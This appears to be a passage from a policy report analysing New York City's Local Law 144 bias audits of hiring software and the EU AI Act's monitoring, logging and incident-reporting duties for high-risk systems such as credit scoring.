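According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), the law covers software that uses statistics or AI to give candidates a score, label, ranking or recommendation. It applies only if the employer relies on that output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. The same CV-scoring software is therefore covered if an employer bases 60% of its decision on the score and 40% on an interview, but exempt if another employer reverses those weights.

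The employer is responsible for the audit even if it rents the tool. A vendor can commission one audit for many customers, and an employer may rely on that audit if the employer contributed its own data or has never used the tool. The auditor may use invented test data only if there are too few real applicants for a statistically significant result.

An independent auditor can't have helped develop, distribute or use the tool. During the audit, it can't be employed by the employer or the vendor, or have a financial interest in either. But the employer or vendor may choose and pay the auditor.

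The employer must post a summary on its website with the date of the audit, the source of the data, the results for each group, and the number of applicants whose sex or race is unknown. It must also give candidates who live in the city 10 business days' notice that it will use the tool, though it doesn't have to offer them an alternative. The fine is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

### The impact ratio

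The audit compares how often the tool selects people from different groups:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.30 / 0.40, or 0.75. The auditor calculates ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, but doesn't have to consider age or disability.

Under a federal rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence that a selection method disadvantages a group, though it doesn't prove discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.5 has complied with it, although other discrimination laws still apply.

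In small groups, the ratio depends heavily on chance. In one of the department's examples, the tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, which gives them a ratio of 0.789. One more selection would raise it to 0.90, and one fewer would lower it to 0.68. The table shows how often chance leads to the wrong answer when the most selected group is large and has a selection rate of 50%.

| People in the smaller group | Equal treatment, but ratio below 0.8 | True ratio 0.7, but measured at 0.8 or more |
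|---|---|---|
| 17 | 17% | 38% |
| 100 | 2% | 17% |
| 1,000 | practically never | less than 0.1% |

The rules let an auditor leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, however many people it contains. Among 100,000 applicants, the auditor could omit a group of 1,900, even though its ratio would be very reliable. In another of the department's examples, with 168 applicants, groups of four are too large to omit. The employer must still publish the number of applicants and the selection rate for an omitted group, so a reader can work out the ratio.

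If a tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor calculates what share of each group scores above the median. But few employers interview exactly half of their applicants. Suppose 55% of men and 45% of women score above the median, a ratio of 0.82. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width and the employer interviews only the top tenth, it will interview about 12% of the men and 8% of the women. The ratio at that cut-off is 0.64, but the audit doesn't have to report it.

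### How a useless tool can pass

The law doesn't require any test of whether the tool picks good candidates. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job and 200 of them would do it well. A tool that picks 300 applicants at random will include about 60 of those 200, so about one in five of its picks would do the job well, the same share as among all applicants. But it will select about 30% of each large group, so the impact ratios for those groups will all be close to 1.

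Employers would struggle to measure accuracy anyway, because they never see how rejected candidates would have performed. Banks have the same problem with rejected loan applicants.

Some published audits don't test the tool's real choices. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected 116 audits published by early November 2024. At least one used fake applicants whose scores came from a random-number function. If the function treats every group alike, such an audit will tend to produce good ratios for any tool, including a biased one.

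### Looking for audits at 391 employers

In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) tested whether applicants could find the audits and notices. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell students searched the websites, LinkedIn pages and Indeed pages of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. Most of the employers had recently hired Cornell graduates, so the sample leans towards professional jobs. The researchers then checked the students' findings and emailed the employers to ask about anything the students had missed, which turned up two more audits.

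| | Employers | Audit reports | Notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had published both an audit and a notice, but the others did not necessarily break the law. An employer with no audit on its website may not use a hiring tool, or may not rely on one enough for the law to apply. Some employers may have sent the notice by email, which the students couldn't see because they didn't submit applications. Others may never have heard of the law, or may have an audit that they prefer not to publish. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider can't tell whether an employer is breaking the law or is exempt from it.

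The compliance rate is therefore unknown. The 18 audits would mean 60% compliance if 30 of the 391 employers used a covered tool, but only 6% if 300 did. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

The published results may also be unusually favourable. Only 9 of the 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, but auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many, if not most, tools on the market fall below 0.8. Some auditors also had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't publish it. If 40 of 100 audits contained a bad result, and employers published all 60 good audits but only 4 of the bad ones, about 6% of the published audits would contain a bad result.

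Employers have a reason to withhold a bad audit, because it could become evidence in a discrimination case. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum fine at $547,500 a year, while a federal case can cost much more. The risk of a federal case may have shrunk since then. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) reports a federal memo from June 2026 arguing against enforcement based on unequal outcomes, but applicants can still sue.

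Gerchick and colleagues found that 53% of their audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8. Much of the difference between this figure and the 9 in 386 (2.3%) comes from counting audits instead of ratios. A full audit reports up to 23 ratios (2 for sex, 7 for race and 14 for combinations). If each ratio had an independent 2.3% chance of being below 0.8, about 42% of such audits would contain at least one.

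Missing data may be a bigger problem, because 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose a tool selects 45 of 100 known Black applicants and half of the group with the highest selection rate, a ratio of 0.90. If another 50 applicants didn't state their race and all of them were Black, the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.60 to 1.27, depending on how many of them were selected. Gerchick and colleagues calculated such ranges for the published audits and found that, in the worst case, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. The figure fell to 28% when they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones.

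### The Comptroller's audit of the city

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of how the city enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective". The department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations.

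The 17 cases may not have been at 17 different companies. The fullest account is *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, who write for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits. It says the cases concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and the public posting. The department had taken the 32 names from lists of employers known to have published an audit, so its review could not have found employers that had published none.

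The city relied mainly on complaints, and the Comptroller's staff tested that system by phoning the city's 311 helpline. Three-quarters of their calls about hiring tools never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law. The department had received only two complaints in two years, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a vendor's blog post.

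The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. The lack of evidence is a weak argument, because a department that receives few complaints and rarely looks for breaches itself will see little evidence of them. The department fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and one in part. It promised to track complaints, check that audits happen every year, consult the city's technology office, and ask employers to demonstrate their tools. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare, set up a process for finding breaches without relying on complaints, or fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found.

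WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that in 2026 the department gained more money, more staff, a new Research and Analytics Division and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that Levine's plan for AI emphasises enforcing existing laws. The New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) requires a study of how automated hiring tools affect employees.

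The department can now do more, but its new resources must also cover subscriptions, hidden fees and personalised pricing. In August the Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) still treated stricter enforcement of Local Law 144 as dependent on the department carrying out the recommendations.

### What happens between audits

A yearly audit can miss a large change for more than a year. Suppose a tool selects 40% of men and 40% of women until the vendor updates it at the start of October, after which it selects only 28% of women. The ratio of women's selection rate to men's is now 0.70. An audit of the whole calendar year averages the nine months before the update with the three after it, giving women a selection rate of 37% and a ratio of 0.93. The tool passes, and the next audit is a year away. The rules don't require a new audit after an update.

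The employer could calculate the same ratio every month from records it already has. With 500 men and 500 women applying each month, the ratio would have a 93% chance of falling below 0.8 in October. If the tool still treated men and women equally, the ratio would fall that low by chance in only about one month in 500. An employer with 20 applicants a month can't do this alone, but it could combine its data through the vendor with that of the vendor's other customers.

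Some employers seem to miss even the yearly schedule. Gerchick and colleagues found 25 audit reports from 2023 but could find a 2024 successor for only 13. Employers with no new report may have stopped using the tool or moved the page. Several of the new reports had replaced the old ones at the same web address, and some appeared to use data from the same period as the 2023 reports.

### Who pays the auditor

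An auditor that depends on fees from employers and vendors has a reason not to upset them. Three firms produced 56% of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected. A customer who dislikes one firm's methods can try another, which the researchers call "opinion shopping". One auditor stated in its reports whether tools had "passed" various standards, even when the race or sex of most applicants was missing from the data. The researchers found no published report in which that auditor had failed a tool.

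This doesn't prove that auditors distort their results, since employers may not publish the failures, and more than half of the published audits do contain a low ratio. But the rules leave auditors a lot of discretion. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out that auditors largely decide for themselves how to examine the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Wright and colleagues cite research on air pollution that found that both outside auditors and the firms they inspected reported false data.

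The city could weaken the incentive by assigning auditors itself and paying them from a fund that employers pay into. It could also give auditors more influence. Under Local Law 144 they only report numbers, whereas the 2011 guidance expected validators at banks to be able to get a model changed, even though the banks pay them.

### The case for a modest measure

Wright and colleagues criticise the law but think it is making some initial progress. It makes employers measure what their tools do and consider whether they need them. One employer told the researchers it had stopped using its tools for jobs in New York City. Outsiders can also use the published figures to find mistakes, as Gerchick and colleagues did. Applicants have no such figures for human recruiters, who may be more biased than the software.

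The main danger is that an audit gives applicants false reassurance, which may leave them worse off than if they knew that nobody had checked. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although the public version of the audit didn't give the number of applicants in each group.

According to the Washington Legal Foundation, Connecticut drew on New York's law but will require notices instead of audits from October 2027, though courts may consider evidence of bias testing. Since January 2026, Illinois has banned the use of AI that has a discriminatory effect in employment decisions. The ban addresses discriminatory outcomes directly, but someone still has to measure whether a tool produces them.

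The defence of a modest measure is convincing as long as the public can see the results. Gerchick and colleagues want employers to register an audit with the enforcing agency before they use a tool, and want the agency to keep every report on one public page. The city could go further and require employers to list every tool that scores applicants, including any they consider exempt, and to explain each exemption. Its staff could then check the exemptions, which they can't do now because they can't tell an exempt employer from one that ignores the law.

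## The European Union's monitoring duties for high-risk AI

The European Union's AI Act comes closer to continuous testing than New York's law, which requires one kind of calculation once a year. The developer of a "high-risk" system must monitor it for as long as it is in use, and so must the organisations that use it. But most of these duties don't apply yet, because the EU postponed them in July 2026 with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI.

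The duties will start on 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses, such as hiring and credit scoring. The list excludes software that detects financial fraud, so the duties would not apply to a bank's payment-screening system. The duties will start on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need an outside safety check, such as many medical devices.

Suppose a company sells a machine-learning credit-scoring tool to 20 European banks. The Act calls the company the provider and each bank a deployer. Each bank uses the tool to make 2,000 loans a year, and about 4% of its borrowers, or 80, default within 12 months.

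### Stating the accuracy and keeping the logs

Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy throughout the tool's life. The Act sets no minimum. The supplier chooses the metric and must state it, along with the level of accuracy, in the instructions for use. The Digital Omnibus did not change this article or the ones on logs and banks' duties, according to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which marks the amendments in the text of the Act.

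Suppose the supplier states an AUC of 0.78 among borrowers. A bank with 80 defaults a year can measure it only to within about 0.06, so a result of 0.73 would not show that the stated figure was wrong. A supplier that states only the AUC also leaves out calibration.

Article 12 requires the tool to record events automatically while it runs. The supplier and the bank must each keep the logs they control for a period that suits the tool's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law provides otherwise. Six months is too short for credit. If the bank makes a loan in January 2028, a supplier that keeps only the minimum could delete the log in July, but the borrower might not default until the end of the year. Nobody could then check which version of the tool produced the score, or from what data. Banks must keep their logs with the records that financial law requires, possibly for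 longer than six months, but that rule doesn't cover software companies.

*AI trustworthiness framework*, a draft logging standard from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, addresses part of this problem. If a possible harm is irreversible, the supplier would have to keep logs until someone can identify the harm and trace its cause. But a wrongly refused loan may not count as irreversible, so the supplier would do better to base the retention period on the label delay, the time it takes to learn whether a decision was correct.

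The draft counts changes in accuracy or data quality as events, as well as expected changes that don't happen, such as a monthly credit bureau update that never arrives. The logs should also let an investigator check that the tool was running the version the supplier put on the market, which would help a customer discover an unannounced update.

### The supplier's plan and the bank's part in it

Article 72 requires the supplier to have a post-market monitoring plan and to "actively and systematically collect, document and analyse" data on the tool's performance. Where relevant, the supplier must also analyse how the tool interacts with other AI systems (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 72*). The supplier must use the data to check that the tool still meets the Act's requirements, including accuracy.

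Suppose the plan requires the supplier to investigate if the AUC over a year's loans falls below 0.75. With repayment records from all 20 banks, a tool still at 0.78 would almost never trigger the rule, and one that had fallen to 0.74 would trigger it about nine times in ten. A single bank applying the same rule to its own loans would get a false alarm about one year in six and miss the fall to 0.74 nearly four times in ten.

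So the supplier needs the banks' records, and relying on them may be the weakest point in the design. Article 72 mentions data that "may be provided by deployers" but gives the supplier no clear right to demand it. Article 26 requires a bank to monitor the tool according to the supplier's instructions and to inform the supplier "where relevant". The Act requires a written agreement between the supplier and any company that provides components for the tool, and the Omnibus added fines for breaking that rule, but the Act requires no similar agreement with the banks. If only 12 of the 20 banks sent records, the margin of error would grow only slightly, from 0.014 to 0.017, but the eight that sent nothing might be the ones where the tool works badly.

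Article 26 also requires a bank to suspend use of the tool and inform the supplier and the authorities if it has reason to think that using the tool as instructed may present a risk. EU product law defines such a risk as potential harm "beyond that considered reasonable and acceptable". A lower AUC may cost the bank money without meeting that definition, while discrimination would more clearly meet it. The Act sets no numerical threshold, but the supplier's instructions could usefully state one. The bank also needs another way to assess applicants while the tool is suspended.

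| Duty | Who has to act | Data needed | Who holds the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the accuracy (Article 15) | Supplier | Results on past loans | Supplier |
| Record events and keep logs (Articles 12 and 19) | Supplier, with the bank keeping its own logs | Inputs, scores, model version | Whoever runs the software |
| Monitor for the tool's whole life (Article 72) | Supplier | Repayment records from every customer | Banks |
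| Monitor use and suspend it (Article 26) | Bank | Local results and complaints, changes to the model, problems at other banks | Bank for the first two, supplier for the others |
| Report serious incidents (Article 73) | Supplier | Evidence of the harm and of its cause | Bank for the harm, supplier for the cause |

### When a fault becomes a serious incident

The supplier must report a serious incident as soon as it establishes that the tool caused or probably caused the incident. *Article 73* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the deadlines, which run from the day the supplier or, where applicable, the bank becomes aware of the incident.

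| Incident | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of people's rights across several countries | 2 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Other serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

The supplier may submit an incomplete first report. Before telling the authorities about the problem, it must not alter the tool, for example by retraining the model, in any way that could affect a later investigation of the causes. After receiving the report, the authority has seven days to take appropriate measures.

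A credit tool is unlikely to cause a death, so its most likely serious incident is unlawful discrimination. Suppose a bank finds that the tool approves 45% of applicants from an ethnic minority and 60% of other applicants with similar incomes. The gap alone doesn't prove discrimination, so it is unclear whether the 15-day reporting period starts with the calculation, a complaint or a lawyer's opinion. If the same fault affected customers in several countries, the supplier might have only two days to report it.

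The Commission was due to issue guidance on reporting serious AI incidents by August 2025. It published a draft and a reporting template that September, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* (2025). Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from August 2026 (*European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*), but the Commission doesn't appear to have published one. DLA Piper (2025) reports broad criticism from industry that many terms in the definition of a serious incident are vague or undefined.

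The bank needs to know applicants' ethnicity to find the gap, but EU data protection law normally makes this hard to record. The Omnibus lets banks process such data to look for bias, under strict conditions, but doesn't require them to. One condition is that nobody else may have access to the data, so the supplier can't collect the records of all 20 banks and compare ethnic groups itself. Each bank would have to do the calculation and send only totals, and small banks would have few applicants in some groups.

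As with the FDA's reporting rules, the deadlines begin only when somebody notices a problem, so a supplier whose customers never look for discrimination may have nothing to report.

### Banks and medical devices

A bank that builds its own scoring tool is both provider and deployer. It may include the monitoring plan in the checks that financial law already requires, as long as the protection is equivalent. Having both roles also removes the main weakness in monitoring, because the bank holds the model, the logs and the repayment records. The company in the example can't combine its plan with those checks, since it isn't a financial institution. Its customers benefit from a separate rule, under which a bank fulfils the monitoring duty in Article 26 by following the financial rules on internal governance. That rule refers only to monitoring, so banks shouldn't assume that it also covers the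 duties to suspend the tool and report incidents.

Makers of medical devices may also use their existing surveillance plans. EU device law already requires such plans, whereas the FDA has no general rule requiring makers to keep measuring accuracy. Under the AI Act, device makers will report only breaches of fundamental rights, to avoid double reporting. If chest X-ray software began to miss more collapsed lungs in all patients, the maker would deal with any resulting injuries under device law. If the software missed more in one ethnic group, the maker might have to report under both laws.

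The Commission may also limit some of the AI Act's duties for such products where device law protects people at least as well. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify the cases. It can limit the duties on logs and accuracy, among others, but not those in Article 72.

### What the Omnibus changed

The original Act required the Commission to write a binding template for the monitoring plan, with a list of what each plan must contain. The Commission now has to publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. The European Union says this lets suppliers design monitoring to suit their own organisation. *Chapter IX* on artificialintelligenceact.eu shows the old and new wording side by side.

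It is unclear whether Articles 72 and 73 already apply, because they are in a different chapter from the duties that the Omnibus postponed. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* treats them as having applied to AI in regulated products since 2 August 2026. On that reading, the Omnibus brought these two articles forward by a year, although it was meant to delay the duties. *Digital Omnibus AI*, by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, also warns companies not to assume that every deadline has been extended.

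It seems more natural to read the Act as not yet requiring this monitoring, because the test of whether a system is high-risk is in the postponed part of the Act, and a monitoring plan has to check requirements that don't apply yet. Systems launched before the new dates are also exempt until their design changes significantly.

That exemption could matter more than the delay. If the company sells its tool to one bank on 1 December 2027, it can keep selling the same model to other banks without any of the new duties. It loses the exemption if it significantly changes the design. It is uncertain whether retraining on newer loans would count as such a change, so a company whose tool has drifted has a reason not to retrain it. Only systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline, 2 August 2030.

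### The state of the standards

A supplier that follows a European standard is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act once the EU has listed the standard in its Official Journal. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first of these standards in July. It covers quality management and took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. It should help a supplier to organise its monitoring, but quality management concerns procedures, and a supplier could follow them all while using an uninformative metric.

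The more technical standards are still drafts. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government list from July, includes drafts on logging, human oversight, cybersecurity and bias. The European accuracy draft it lists covers computer vision. An international standard for measuring how well AI classifies or predicts, which would suit a credit tool better, was also unfinished. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) and the logging draft both went out for comment in May, and the logging draft is forecast for publication on 30 May 2027.

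CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes exceptional measures to speed up the work. A draft that wins enough support in the public enquiry can skip the final vote, with any comments held over for the next version. The law firm CMS reports that a smaller group would also finish the most delayed drafts, and that several members of the technical committee warned of damage to consensus and serious unintended consequences. A supplier might build its logs to the first version and have to change them soon afterwards.

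### Whether the design can work

Critics can argue that the Act requires measurements for which there is no agreed method. NIST's workshops found the same lack of validated methods, and Article 15 requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks. Without benchmarks, two suppliers could report accuracy in ways that a bank can't compare, and an authority would struggle to show that either supplier had chosen a poor measure.

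The defence of not setting a common metric is that uses differ too much. A credit tool's predictions can be checked only after a year, while a radiologist may check an X-ray tool's answer within the hour. A fixed list of metrics would probably suit one of them badly, and suppliers would have a reason to measure only what the list required.

This is a good argument for leaving the metric open, but not for leaving everything else open. A template could require every plan to state which metric it uses and why, what result triggers an investigation, who supplies the ground truth, and how long the logs are kept, without prescribing the answers. The voluntary template may still have some influence, because an authority could ask a supplier why it left something out.

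The EU justified the delay by saying that standards were late and national authorities were not ready. Both are real obstacles, because a supplier that designed its system in 2026 might have had to rebuild it for a standard published in 2027, and it can't report an incident to an authority that doesn't exist. But *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that civil society groups were urging EU leaders in November to back full enforcement.

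The new timetable also gives suppliers only three months between the deadline for the monitoring template and the start of the duties for credit scoring. Each member state must have a regulatory sandbox for AI by 2 August 2027. If the credit tool entered one that day, its first loans would not have a full 12-month record until August 2028, eight months after the duties begin. The supplier could still use the sandbox to test whether the logs are complete, whether banks send their data and whether staff can switch the tool off.

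The case for delay is strongest for duties that depend on a standard or a working authority. It is weak for keeping logs and collecting repayment records, which a supplier can do now and can't do retrospectively. A supplier that waits for the template in September 2027 won't have a full year of loan outcomes until at least late 2028. The delay also reduces the number of systems the duties will cover when they begin, because every tool launched before December 2027 can stay outside the Act until someone redesigns it.
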